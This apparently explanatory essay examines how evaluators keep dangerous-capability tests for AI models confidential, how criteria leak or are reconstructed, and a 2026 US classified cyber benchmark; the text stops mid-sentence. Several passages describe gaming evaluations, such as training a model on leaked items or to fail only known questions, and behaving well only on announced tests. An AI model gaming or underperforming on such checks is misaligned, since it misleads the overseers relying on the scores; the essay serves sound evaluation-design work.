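# Keeping dangerous-capability tests for AI secret: how the criteria get out, what exposure does, and how to design for it

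## What a confidential capability test hides, and from whom

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as making a pathogen or breaking into a power company's network. Government institutes in Britain and the United States, outside companies, and AI developers run these tests. An evaluator is anyone who writes or runs one. The results inform decisions about when to release a model and what safeguards to add. Evaluators publish part of what goes into these tests and keep the rest confidential, for reasons that differ by part.

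### From a risk to a decision

A harmless, invented example shows the steps. Hotels have bought a small room safe and worry that a chatbot could coach an untrained guest to open one. The evaluator starts with a risk model, which is an account of how the harm would happen. Here, a guest is alone in someone else's room for an hour with a phone and a screwdriver. Most such guests fail today because they don't understand the lock. The dangerous capability is therefore coaching a beginner past the lock, and the evaluator decides it becomes serious once most beginners would succeed within the hour.

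The evaluator cannot send volunteers into occupied rooms, so it uses two substitute tests. It writes 100 questions on the lock and its faults, with a reference answer to each. It also bolts a safe to a bench and has beginners try to open it with and without a chatbot. Suppose the bench trials show that most beginners can open the safe with help from a chatbot that scores about 70 on the questions. The evaluator sets the threshold at 60 to leave a margin, and the developer agrees in advance to delay the release of any chatbot that scores 60 or more until it refuses requests for help opening the safe. A new model scores 64, so the developer delays its release.

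Tests for real dangers have the same structure. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, gives the example of a bioweapon. Researchers cannot watch an amateur build one with a model's help, but they can check whether the model helps that person pass a multiple-choice test on synthesising a pathogen. Developers then set the pass condition some way below the dangerous level, because they cannot run evaluations constantly. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's evaluator, set itself the goal of deciding in advance which results count as over the threshold.

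A high score on a capability test is stronger evidence than a low one. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research non-profit, argue that a success proves the capability, while a failure may only mean that the evaluator prompted the model badly. They cite a test of finding and exploiting software flaws in which GPT-4 Turbo succeeded on 5% of one class of flaw. With better tools and prompting, the same model succeeded on 71% on the first attempt. Techniques for drawing out a capability therefore affect the result, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities among the things that could be sensitive to share.

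### The layers of the criteria

The criteria are everything that decides the outcome of a test, and they come in layers. The results and the participants' names often stay confidential too.

| Layer | In the hotel-safe test | What the evaluator can do after exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Scope rule: which models must take the test | Every chatbot above a stated amount of training computation | Redraw it, though a developer may already have built a model just under the old line |
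| Subject matter | Room safes, and this make in particular | Add subjects, but nobody will forget which ones caused worry |
| Items: the single questions or tasks | The 100 questions | Write a parallel form, a new set to the same specification and difficulty |
| Answer key | The reference answers, including the lock's weak point | Write a new key for new items; the weak point stays known |
| Scoring rule: how responses become a score | One point for each fault correctly named | Change it, and lose the comparison with earlier scores |
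| Threshold | 60 out of 100 | Move it, as far as the risk model allows |
| Results | The model scored 64 | Nothing, although the result matters less once newer models arrive |
| Names of participants | The developer and the locksmiths who advised | Nothing |

The answer key can be only partly replaced after a leak. Each answer combines wording, which the evaluator can rewrite in an afternoon, with knowledge about the world, which it cannot replace. If that knowledge gets out, writing a new answer doesn't undo the exposure, because the biology stays the same. The same is true of any test item whose wording reveals a hazardous method. The threshold is easy to change, but the bench trials tied it to a level of real risk, so an evaluator that moves it only because someone found it out is no longer measuring what it set out to measure.

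### Why evaluators keep them back

One reason to keep a test confidential is information hazard, the risk that true information will cause harm once it is known. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which sums up two years of testing, says the institute does not disclose the details of high-risk tasks, "to prevent misuse". The risk model behind the test items can be hazardous too, because, according to the institute, detailed risk modelling often draws on highly sensitive information about paths to harm and the people who might take them.

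Secrecy also helps keep the test valid. A model trained on the questions may repeat memorised answers, and its score is then a poor measure of its ability. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) therefore treats keeping the questions out of the training set as critical. Developers can also tailor a model to a test without seeing any of the questions, if they know how it will be scored. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) gives the example of a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories. If its owner knows that the evaluator will count only the share of true cases it catches, the owner can raise that share at the expense of everything else, for instance by flagging nearly every case.

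Their other example comes from the car industry. Volkswagen fitted cars with software that recognised the official US emissions test from steering position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, and cut back the emission controls at all other times. Bucknall and colleagues suppose that Volkswagen could not have written this software without detailed knowledge of the test procedure, which is plausible but can't be tested. They add that an AI developer would not need anything so elaborate, because it usually knows when its system is being tested and keeps control of that system during the test.

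The remaining reason for confidentiality is to protect commercial and state secrets. Developers guard the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its design, its training data and the workings of its safeguards. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that disclosing training data helps evaluators work out what a model may have learned, but also raises risks to security and intellectual property. If the model is unreleased, even a test result can reveal a trade secret. Governments also have secrets to protect. Hickok (2026) explains in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that classifying the US cyber benchmark keeps adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect.

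These reasons do not always apply together. A set of hard programming puzzles is harmless but loses its value as a test if developers train models on it. A recipe for a toxin is hazardous even if no one uses it to test a model.

### Four parties

An evaluator may want to keep a secret from the public, from would-be attackers, from the developer whose model it is testing, or from the model itself. Publication reveals the secret to all four, but a more limited disclosure may reach only some of them.

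Of the parties a test can be hidden from, the developer and the model are the easiest to confuse. A developer's staff can read every question in a test but keep the file out of the training data, so that the model isn't trained on the questions. The reverse also happens, when a model with internet access finds an answer during the test that nobody at the developer has seen.

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, does not test for dangerous capabilities, but it shows what happens when an evaluator hides test material from the wrong party. Its makers kept the problems unpublished, yet Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, noted in a call for proposals that OpenAI had access to the benchmark and ran the test on its own model, o3. The model scored 25%, where earlier models had scored under 2%. OpenAI also gave o3 far more computation per problem, so the scores alone cannot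 show whether access made any difference. Keeping the problems from the public did little to protect the result, because the knowledge that mattered was the developer's.

In hazardous biology, by contrast, information hazard is a good reason to keep test questions from somebody planning an attack, but not a strong reason to keep them from a developer's biosecurity staff. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a developer running the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test on its own model. The test has 100 questions on laboratory methods and troubleshooting, about pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use in weapons. A developer that runs the test itself has to hold the questions, which weakens the test's validity because readers must trust the developer not to train on them.

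### Leak, reconstruction, contamination

Exposure is any event in which the tested model, or anyone outside the permitted group, learns part of the criteria. It takes different forms, and their names are easy to confuse.

A leak is exposure through a person, document or system that held the material. In the hotel-safe test, for example, a contractor might forward the spreadsheet of questions to a friend at the developer. Reconstruction means working out the criteria from scores, decisions or public facts. The developer might submit a dozen versions of its chatbot, see that those scoring 58 and 59 passed while one scoring 60 did not, and infer the threshold.

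Contamination is the presence of test items or answers in a model's training data, or within its reach during the test. It can follow a leak, as when somebody posts the forwarded spreadsheet on a website and the next training run includes that page. It can also happen without anyone learning anything about the test. NIST, the US standards agency, uses "solution contamination" for cases where a model solves a task with information it would not have in the realistic setting. In NIST's example, models had to repair software, but the project's stored history contained later changes, so a model could find the repair there.

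Whether a test is still secret depends on whom it is being kept from. Bucknall and colleagues show why with set notation. Let *I*<sub>M</sub> be everything the model's owner knows and *P*<sub>E</sub> everything the evaluator wants to keep from that owner. The evaluator's secrets are intact if *P*<sub>E</sub> ∩ *I*<sub>M</sub> = ∅, meaning that the two sets have no member in common. Replacing the model's owner with the public or an attacker may change both the result and the list of things worth protecting.

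Six layers of criteria and four parties make 24 separate questions about who has learned what. Suppose the contractor's spreadsheet held 30 of the 100 items and no answers. The developer now knows those 30 items but not the key or the threshold. Attackers have learned nothing new, and the model is unaffected unless someone trains it on the file. The evaluator should distrust the score on those 30 items, replace them, and keep the rest of the test. If a magazine instead prints the lock's weak point without mentioning the test, no items have leaked, but the hotels have a serious security problem. An evaluator that recorded both cases only as "compromised" would not know what to do next.

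### How evaluators describe their own practice

Descriptions of confidential capability tests published in 2025 and 2026 are mostly about secrecy from the public. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the part of NIST that tests models for the US government. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on a Chinese model, labels each test as public, non-public or private. How much CAISI discloses varies with the subject. For its private cyber safeguards test, it gives the number of requests, 30, and the kinds of activity they cover. For its private biology test, it writes only two sentences, explaining that it used select sensitive queries and marked the answers for compliance and detail but not for accuracy.

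Other organisations may have received the items in a "non-public" test. For the same assessment, CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own cloud-based servers but reached the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services, so its tasks for those models passed through the host, the organisation whose computers run the tested model. Hosts can usually see what evaluators send them. CAISI is aware of the issue. Hansen reports in *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews* that when CAISI sought companies to host open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download), it specified that the companies should not retain the data.

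The label "semi-private" makes possible exposure clearer. In its evaluation of another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) explains that a semi-private set of reasoning puzzles may have reached a limited number of third parties. It also calls the same set "held-out and uncontaminated", which is a stronger claim. Evaluators withhold held-out items from developers so that nobody can train a model on them, but if third parties had access to these puzzles, someone might have done so.

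CAISI's figures from that evaluation show why evaluators want such sets. On a public test of software repair, DeepSeek's model scored 74% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On PortBench, a non-public programming test that CAISI wrote, they scored 44% and 60%. Training on public tests could produce that pattern, but some of the difference may reflect what each test measures. The gap was nearly as wide on a set of hacking puzzles that CAISI lists as public, where DeepSeek's model scored an estimated 32%, based on part of the set, and Opus 4.6 scored 46%.

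The UK AI Security Institute makes a different choice about what to disclose. It says that it wrote its chemistry and biology question sets privately, that each has more than 280 open-ended questions, and that human experts scored 48% and 38% on them. It also explains that it marks laboratory protocols on a ten-point scale, where a score under five means an essential component is missing. It withholds the details of high-risk tasks, and it does not set out to compare named models or developers. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that the institute had evaluated 22 anonymised models and published only two detailed evaluations. Names can be confidential in the United States too. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the deputy director of the National Security Agency did not say which companies had joined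 the government's voluntary testing programme.

Validity is the reason evaluators most readily give in public for keeping tests secret. Scale AI, which builds tests with CAISI (now CAISSI), released a 600-question chemistry benchmark in October 2026. The company's head of policy told reporters that the key was to make sure no model had seen the questions before, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. NIST gives the same reason for a separate programme, which tests models on blind datasets in genomics, quantum science and public safety, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*.

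Evaluators do not yet have a common standard for describing their secrecy measures. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian industry ministry, accepts that disclosure will vary between developers, governments and independent researchers. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed reporting format, would have evaluators state what secrecy measures apply to sensitive prompts, items and scoring, and how those measures reduce reproducibility. A useful entry would also state who has seen the questions. A reader deciding whether to trust a score needs to know whether the developer or the host has seen them, and the label "non-public" could apply even if either had.

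## Choosing which parts to keep secret

Once an evaluator has worked out who could learn each layer of its criteria, it still has to decide which layers are worth hiding. Designers of ciphers, computer defences, school tests and bank regulation faced the same choice earlier, and their theories differ because they start from different assumptions. None of the theories was developed with AI models in mind, so the evaluator needs to check their assumptions as well as their conclusions.

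### Few secrets, and easy ones to replace

The Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for a military cipher in *La cryptographie militaire* in 1883. The most famous is that the system must not depend on secrecy and can fall into enemy hands without harm. He used "the system" to mean the tables, dictionaries and machines that the correspondents used. Only the key had to stay secret, and the correspondents had to be able to memorise it and change it at will. He reasoned that many officers need the tables, so each battle one of them joins gives the enemy another chance to capture a set, even if everyone with access is loyal.

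*Kerckhoffs’ Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) argues that every secret in any security system is a possible point of failure, and that designers should therefore keep few secrets and make them easy to replace.

The items are the part of a capability test most like a cryptographic key, because the evaluator can replace them with a parallel form. The evaluator should assume that developers will find out about the rest of the test, such as the question format and the bench trials. It doesn't have to publish those parts, but the test should still work if someone else does.

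Kerckhoffs also answered an objection that evaluators could raise today. Some officers thought a weak cipher was good enough, because most orders matter for only three or four hours and the army could always change the key. He replied that some messages stay sensitive for much longer, and that an enemy who has broken one message can immediately read every later message in the same key. He also doubted that an army on a long campaign could change keys whenever it wanted. An evaluator that reuses its questions from model to model has a similar problem, because a single exposure damages all later scores and the evaluator may not have a replacement set ready.

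The comparison with ciphers fails for hazardous answers because the evaluator cannot replace them. The evaluator can only limit how many people have them, or choose questions that indicate the dangerous skill without containing the dangerous step.

### What attackers learn and what defenders learn

Computer security experts often say that there is no security through obscurity, but a slogan of the Second World War was "loose lips sink ships." In *New paper on Security and Obscurity* (2004), Peter Swire, then a law professor at Ohio State University, asked how disclosure could both improve security and harm it. His model compares how much a disclosure helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. Defenders gain when critics find flaws in the design, when someone works out a repair, or when more people learn that they need one. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*,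 a synopsis of his article, lists his names for the four combinations of high or low help to each side.

| | Defenders gain little | Defenders gain a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Attackers gain little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Attackers gain a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

Different parts of a capability test belong in different cells. A would-be poisoner would learn almost nothing from how markers award points for a laboratory protocol, and publishing it lets other scientists criticise the marking, so it belongs under open source. A reference answer that contains a missing step in making a toxin belongs under military. The weak point of the hotel safe belongs under information sharing, because burglars would like to know it and the hotels need it to fix their safes.

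According to the synopsis, Swire thinks disclosure helps defenders most when there are many of them, when nobody can reach them without also reaching the attackers, and when no chain of command can make them act. Few of these conditions hold for the most advanced AI models, because a handful of companies build them and an evaluator can tell each company privately what it found. The conditions do hold for open-weight models, because anyone may be running a copy.

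Repetition also matters in Swire's model. A trick that surprises the first attacker works less well against someone who can probe the defences with little effort and learn from each attempt, as hackers do with firewalls and mass-market software. According to Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), Swire calls the amount learned per attack *L*, and secrecy helps an eavesdropper a great deal. A developer that takes a hidden test once and is told only that it passed learns little. If it can submit a new version every week and see the score each time, *L* is much higher and secrecy helps less.

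Research on software flaws offers some evidence of how much disclosure helps attackers. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared flaws that researchers disclosed in full with flaws that they disclosed in a limited way. The fully disclosed flaws had a higher risk of a first attack, and attacks on them spread faster and reached more of the possible targets. The open-source assumption that disclosure gives attackers little help was wrong in that setting. These results cover only the attackers' half of Swire's comparison, and an evaluator would also want to know what defenders gained.

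Swire claimed that there is no necessary difference between computer security and physical security. Aitel (2004), a security specialist replying on the same mailing list, objected that people notice a stolen chair but may not notice that somebody hacked them. His objection also applies to test questions, because an evaluator still has the file after somebody copies it, and may go on trusting a test that stopped being secret months ago.

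The matrix also applies only when attackers and defenders are different people. In AI testing, the developer can be both. If an evaluator tells a developer which questions its model got right, the developer can use the list to remove the dangerous ability or to train the model to fail only those questions. The evaluator can check which happened by retesting with a parallel form, since a model that has lost the ability should also fail questions the developer has never seen.

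### Hidden topics or announced topics

Police who can patrol only part of a road may hide their positions or announce them. If the fine is high, drivers who don't know where the police are will slow down everywhere. If it is low, they will speed everywhere, so the police would do better to announce their positions and slow the traffic at least there. In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006), the economist Edward Lazear used this comparison to work out when a school should tell pupils what an exam will cover. He concluded that announcing the exact requirements suits pupils for whom learning takes a lot of effort.

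The same calculation applies to an AI developer. Suppose a model has 100 dangerous capabilities, and guarding each one, for example by training the model to refuse, takes 1 unit of effort. The evaluator has time to test 20. If the topics are hidden, each capability has a 20% chance of being tested. If each failure carries a penalty equivalent to 10 units of effort, the average penalty for leaving a capability unguarded is 0.2 × 10 = 2. That is more than the effort of guarding it, so the developer guards all 100. If each failure carries a penalty of 4, the average is only 0.8, and the developer guards none. If the evaluator had announced the 20 topics, the developer would have guarded those 20, because leaving any of them unguarded would bring a certain penalty of 4.

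| Penalty per failure | Guarded if the 20 topics are hidden | Guarded if they are announced |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 20 |
| 4 | 0 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Hiding the topics is better here whenever the penalty is above 5. Below that, the evaluator can also announce more topics than it can test. With a penalty of 4, it could publish 79 topics and secretly draw 20 of them to test. The average penalty for each listed topic would then be 4 × 20/79, just over 1, and the developer would guard all 79. Schools similarly publish a syllabus but keep the exam questions secret.

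Some capabilities also cost more to guard than others. Suppose the penalty is 10 again, but five of the 100 capabilities cost 3 each to guard. If the evaluator hides every topic, the developer won't guard those five, because the average penalty is only 2. The evaluator could instead announce that it will always test those five and secretly draw its other 15 topics from the remaining 95. The average penalty on each of the 95 is then about 1.6, which is still enough to make guarding them worthwhile, so the developer guards all 100.

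These calculations assume that the developer knows the penalty and the number of tests, that every capability is equally harmful, and that the test never misses an unguarded one. Real tests miss capabilities, often because the evaluator prompted the model badly. If the test catches an unguarded capability only half the time, the hidden penalty of 10 is worth 1 on average instead of 2, and the developer has no clear reason to guard anything. A small or uncertain penalty is a reason to announce more, and the penalty is hard to estimate where testing is voluntary and the developer sets its own delay.

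Lazear's drivers actually slow down where they expect the police, but a developer might build a model that behaves well only on the announced topics in the announced format, as Volkswagen's cars did on the official emissions test. A detailed list of dangerous capabilities could also give an attacker ideas, a risk that the list of patrols doesn't carry in Lazear's example. An evaluator can reduce both problems by announcing topics in broad terms ("laboratory troubleshooting") and varying the questions.

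### Secret models in bank stress tests

Bank regulators have argued for years about whether to show banks the models they use in stress tests. A stress test estimates how much a bank would lose in an imagined recession, and a bank that does badly must reduce its risk or hold more capital. Daniel Tarullo, then a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned in 2016 that banks with full knowledge of the models would take risks that the models measured poorly. The banks complained that even a careful bank could fail a secret test.

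*Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2020) presents a model in which both sides are partly right. A bank chooses between a safe asset and a risky one. It knows what the risky asset would be worth in a crisis, while the regulator has only a noisy estimate. The bank passes if it chose the safe asset, or if the regulator's estimate of the risky one is above a pass mark that the bank knows in advance. A bank that fails must switch to the safe asset and bear a cost.

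Their example is easier to follow with numbers. The safe asset always pays $1. The risky one pays $2 in normal times and *ω*, between $0 and $1, in a crisis, which has a 10% chance of happening. On average, the risky asset earns the bank 0.9 × 2 + 0.1*ω* − 1 = 0.8 + 0.1*ω* more than the safe one, so the bank always prefers it. Suppose a crisis at a bank with the risky asset also costs everybody else $8.50, or $0.85 on average. Society's gain from the risky asset is then 0.1*ω* − 0.05, which is positive only if *ω* is above 0.5.

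If the regulator reveals its estimate, the bank can game the test by taking the risky asset whenever the estimate is good enough to pass, even if it knows the true value is low. If the regulator keeps the estimate secret, the bank has to consider the chance of failing. Suppose failure costs the bank $2, and an asset with *ω* = 0.5 gains it $0.85 if it passes. The bank will then take the asset only if the chance of passing is above 2/2.85, or about 70%. Under a strict pass mark, the bank might therefore avoid an asset that would have been good for everyone.

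The regulator can correct this by lowering the pass mark until an asset worth exactly 0.5 has a 70% chance of passing. More valuable assets are more likely to pass, so the bank now takes the risky asset when *ω* is above 0.5 and avoids it otherwise, which is what society wants. Leitner and Williams prove that a regulator free to set the pass mark always does better with full secrecy than with full disclosure.

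They also show that partial disclosure can be better still. Suppose failing costs the bank only $0.20. To deter the bank, the regulator would then have to fail an asset worth 0.5 about 81% of the time, and it would reject many good assets too. It can do better by telling the bank whether its estimate is above or below some cutoff. A bank that is told "below" expects to fail and becomes more careful, so the test can be less harsh. In the *Journal of Finance* version, Leitner and Williams (2023) name a strong appetite for risk as one condition that can make some disclosure worthwhile.

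For an AI evaluator, the equivalent policy would be to publish the threshold and keep the details of the scoring rule secret. The equivalent of underinvestment would be a developer removing harmless help with biology because it couldn't tell what might count against it. But secrecy works on the bank because the bank knows more than the regulator and has to act on what it knows. An AI developer may not know whether its model can help make a pathogen until somebody runs the test. In that case, keeping the scoring rule secret makes the developer more cautious without improving its choices.

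The regulator must also be free to set the pass mark, but an evaluator that has tied its threshold to a real level of risk can't lower it just to reassure developers. Leitner and Williams also found that full disclosure beats full secrecy if the banks differ enough and the regulator has to use one pass mark for all of them. AI developers differ a great deal. A delayed release might ruin a small company but barely affect a large one with other products, so the same secret rule could frighten the small company without worrying the large one.

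The Federal Reserve has become more open about its stress-test models. Until 2018 it described them only broadly, according to Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020), a post about the Leitner and Williams paper. From 2019 it released more about certain equations and showed how the models treated hypothetical loan portfolios. In October 2025 it went much further and asked for public comment on the models, the framework for designing recession scenarios, and the 2026 scenarios (Federal Reserve, 2025). The documentation covers the equations, variables, assumptions and reasons, according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*.

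Under the proposed timetable, the Fed would publish draft stress-test scenarios by 15 October each year, final scenarios by 15 February and the model documentation by 15 May (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Sullivan Cromwell discusses Federal Reserve capital stress testing*, 2025). In February 2026 the Fed finalised that year's scenarios and voted to keep banks' existing stress-test capital requirements until 2027, so that it could first revise the models in response to public comments (Federal Reserve, 2026).

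Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, complained that the Board made this change only once a lawsuit had become inevitable, FindKnowDo reports, so the change doesn't prove that secrecy had failed. It also doesn't show that an AI evaluator could safely publish its questions. A bank that knows the scenario still has to buy and sell real assets to improve its result, while a developer may only need to add a file to the training data.

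### When a hidden rule misleads its owner

Even when a test's criteria stay secret, people guess at them, and their guesses can make the test less accurate. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studied a lender that expects applicants to make their records look better and raises its approval threshold to compensate. The lender keeps the threshold secret, so applicants estimate it from what happened to people they know and change their records to meet that estimate.

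Suppose the lender wants to approve everyone whose honest score is at least 50, and applicants are willing to raise their scores by up to 10 points to get a loan. If the rule is public, the lender sets the bar at 60. Applicants with honest scores between 50 and 60 raise them to 60 and get the loan, and nobody below 50 will raise theirs that far, so the lender approves exactly the people it wanted to approve.

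Now suppose the lender hides the bar and applicants think it is 58. Those between 50 and 58 raise their scores to 58 and stop. Those between 58 and 60 do nothing because they think they have already passed. The lender refuses all of them, although every one is creditworthy, so an error of two points harms everyone in a ten-point band. Guessing too high would have done less damage. If they had guessed 62, only those between 50 and 52 would have lost out, because they would have thought the bar was beyond their reach.

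Ghalme and colleagues call the resulting loss the price of opacity. Let *f* be the lender's rule and *g* the applicants' guess at it, and let err(*f*, *g*) be the share of applicants whom the lender misjudges when it uses *f* and they respond to *g*. Then

price of opacity = err(*f*, *g*) − err(*f*, *f*).

A positive price means the lender would have judged applicants more accurately by publishing the rule. Ghalme and colleagues prove that the price must be positive if the share of applicants whose outcome changes under secrecy is more than twice the open rule's error rate. Each changed outcome either creates a mistake or corrects one, and secrecy can't correct more mistakes than the open rule made, so more than half of the changes must be new mistakes. If the open rule makes many mistakes, secrecy may correct more than it creates, and the price is then negative.

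Ghalme and colleagues tested the effect of hiding a lender's rule on 20,222 loan records from Prosper, a lending website. When simulated applicants had only a few examples to learn from, hiding the rule lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points. With 4,096 examples each, the loss was still about 4 points. In a simpler simulation on artificial data, the loss levelled off at around 30 points, even though the applicants' estimate of the rule was by then very close. The lender had designed its rule for applicants who knew exactly what it required. Ghalme and colleagues show that the usual guarantees return if the lender can predict how applicants will guess the rule.

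An AI evaluator faces this drawback only if it has made its test stricter to allow for gaming and developers then fail to game it as expected. It might then refuse to clear a safe model because the developer prepared the wrong evidence. The calculation also counts every error equally. In this model, secrecy can turn an approval into a refusal but never the reverse, because an applicant who falls short even when they know the bar could not clear it by guessing. Turning away good customers is a serious loss for a lender, but an evaluator worried about a pathogen may accept several needless delays to avoid clearing one dangerous model.

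That reassurance is limited because Ghalme and colleagues assume that the rule stays the same whether or not the lender publishes it, and that improving a record never changes whether the applicant can repay. But AI developers can actually make their models safer, and a developer that doesn't know what the evaluator is looking for may work on the wrong problem.

### Errors that outsiders cannot find

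Secrecy also makes mistakes in the test harder to find, which is probably its largest drawback. Kupiec argues in *A regulatory stress test to-do list* that because bank regulators kept the details of their models confidential, outsiders couldn't check whether the models were accurate. Critics of the classified US benchmark for AI have a similar worry.

FrontierMath, the unpublished mathematics benchmark that OpenAI had access to, shows that a closed test can contain many errors even when expert mathematicians write and vet the problems. In May 2026 its maker, the research organisation Epoch AI, announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI wrote in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that it believed most of the flags were right and would release corrected scores after a thorough human review. The June update addressed errors in 42% of the problems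 and left 338 in the set, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

According to a secondary account at systems-analysis.ru, which fits those figures, Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 original problems and removed 12. Scores rose after the correction, but the ranking of models stayed broadly the same, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a repost of Epoch's news.

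FrontierMath has no published counterpart, so we can't tell how many errors open review would have caught. But the change in scores matters more for a danger test than for a mathematics test. A stable ranking is enough to show which model is best at mathematics, but whether a model crosses a danger threshold depends on its score. A wrong answer key usually makes a model look less capable than it is. In the hotel-safe test, the new chatbot scored 64 against a threshold of 60. If ten of the 100 reference answers had been wrong, and the chatbot's correct answers were spread evenly, it would have scored about 58 and gone on sale.

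Publishing a test doesn't guarantee that anyone will check it. *Review of Comments on Proposed 2026 Stress Test Scenarios* reports that the Federal Reserve received only five comments on those scenarios, although banks have a great deal of money at stake. An evaluator with a closed test can arrange its own checks. It can pay experts who didn't write the questions to answer them without seeing the key, then investigate every disagreement. It can also look closely at questions that strong models consistently "fail", and use an AI model to search for faults, as Epoch did, provided that the model runs where nobody else can keep the questions. Each extra reviewer could leak the test, which is a reason to use a few good ones and to say in the published report how many there were.

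### A decision table

The choices below are starting points for an evaluator that can write new questions and whose results have serious consequences for the developer. If the consequences are weak, the evaluator should announce more of the subject matter. "Attackers" means people who would use the information to cause harm. Hiding something from them normally means hiding it from the public too.

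| Layer | Usual choice | Reason for hiding it | Party to hide it from | Cost of hiding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope rule | Publish | A developer could build a model just under the line | Developers | Developers can't tell whether they must take the test, and nobody can object to a badly drawn line |
| Subject matter | Publish broad topics; hide the details and the final selection | Details could guide an attack, and developers might guard only the selected topics | Attackers (details); developers (selection) | Outside experts can't point out a missing topic, and developers may guard nothing if the penalty is small |
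| Harmless items | Hide until retired | Training on them would spoil the score | The model; also the developer, if somebody else can run the test | Faulty questions survive, and other researchers can't repeat the test |
| Hazardous items | Hide even after retirement | The wording could teach a dangerous method | Attackers and the model; also developer staff who don't need them | Few people are both qualified and permitted to check them |
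| Answer key | Hide; treat hazardous answers as impossible to replace | The model could memorise it, and some answers would help an attacker | The model and attackers; also the developer, if somebody else marks the test | Wrong answers can push a dangerous model's score below the threshold |
| Scoring rule | Publish the general method; hide details that are easy to exploit | A developer could improve the measured result and nothing else | Developers | Developers of safe models prepare the wrong evidence, and readers can't tell what a score means |
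| Threshold | Publish | A developer could adjust a model until it scores just below | Developers | Developers may remove harmless abilities to be safe, and the evaluator could move the threshold after seeing the result |

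## Disclosure through briefings, the press and the courts: the US classified AI benchmark

In 2026 the US government ordered a secret test of how well AI models can hack, and classified the threshold along with the questions. Since then officials have discussed the scheme in public, reporters have published accounts from unnamed sources, and a non-profit group has sued for the documents. The test has stayed secret, but a good deal about the rules for using it has become public.

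### The order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave a group of agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to produce a test and a framework for using it.

The test is a "classified benchmarking process" for AI models' advanced cyber capabilities. The agencies must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, makes that decision, but must first consult White House advisers and the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency. The wording leaves it unclear whether the director only sets the threshold or also decides which models have crossed it.

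The framework is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether the framework covers a model it is building. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", which get it early so that they can strengthen their defences. The developer can help choose these partners. A developer that wanted some banks and power companies to have a model on 1 October could give the government access from about 1 September.

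In this design, the threshold is also the scope rule, whereas most tests keep these two layers of the criteria separate. A developer in the hotel-safe test could tell from its own computing records whether its chatbot had to be tested, but under the order it can't be sure that a model is covered until the government has measured the model.

The order requires secrecy for the benchmark but not for the framework. It also states that its testing provisions do not authorize compulsory licensing, and it creates no rights enforceable in court. It includes no procedure for developers to appeal a result.

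Some people in the industry knew the terms before the president signed. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, after inviting top AI executives. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, compares the two versions. The May draft allowed the government up to 90 days of access. Some industry officials had pushed for 14, so they almost certainly knew what the draft proposed.

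The government began making decisions about particular models before finishing the framework. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which opened the lawsuit over these documents, describes a directive that the Commerce Department's export-control bureau sent to Anthropic on 12 June. The directive gave the company 90 minutes to comply and led to a worldwide suspension of two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Mythos 5 returned first for a limited set of trusted partners that the government has not named, and the bureau lifted all the controls on 30 June.

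OpenAI also agreed in late June to limit new models to partners the government had vetted. This account comes from one side in a lawsuit, but Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) cites press reports for the main events.

### A briefing on Tuesday, a news story on Wednesday

On 3 August an unnamed White House official told reporters that the agencies had finished the framework on time. The official would not describe it, saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The White House also declined to say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

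The White House went through the framework with staff from selected companies on Tuesday 4 August. Axios published details the same day, citing several people briefed on White House meetings. POLITICO followed on Wednesday morning with *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The article cited three people who wanted anonymity because they were passing on private conversations.

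Both outlets reported that the framework leaves out open-weight models. Axios had more detail, which Protect Democracy repeated in its court papers:

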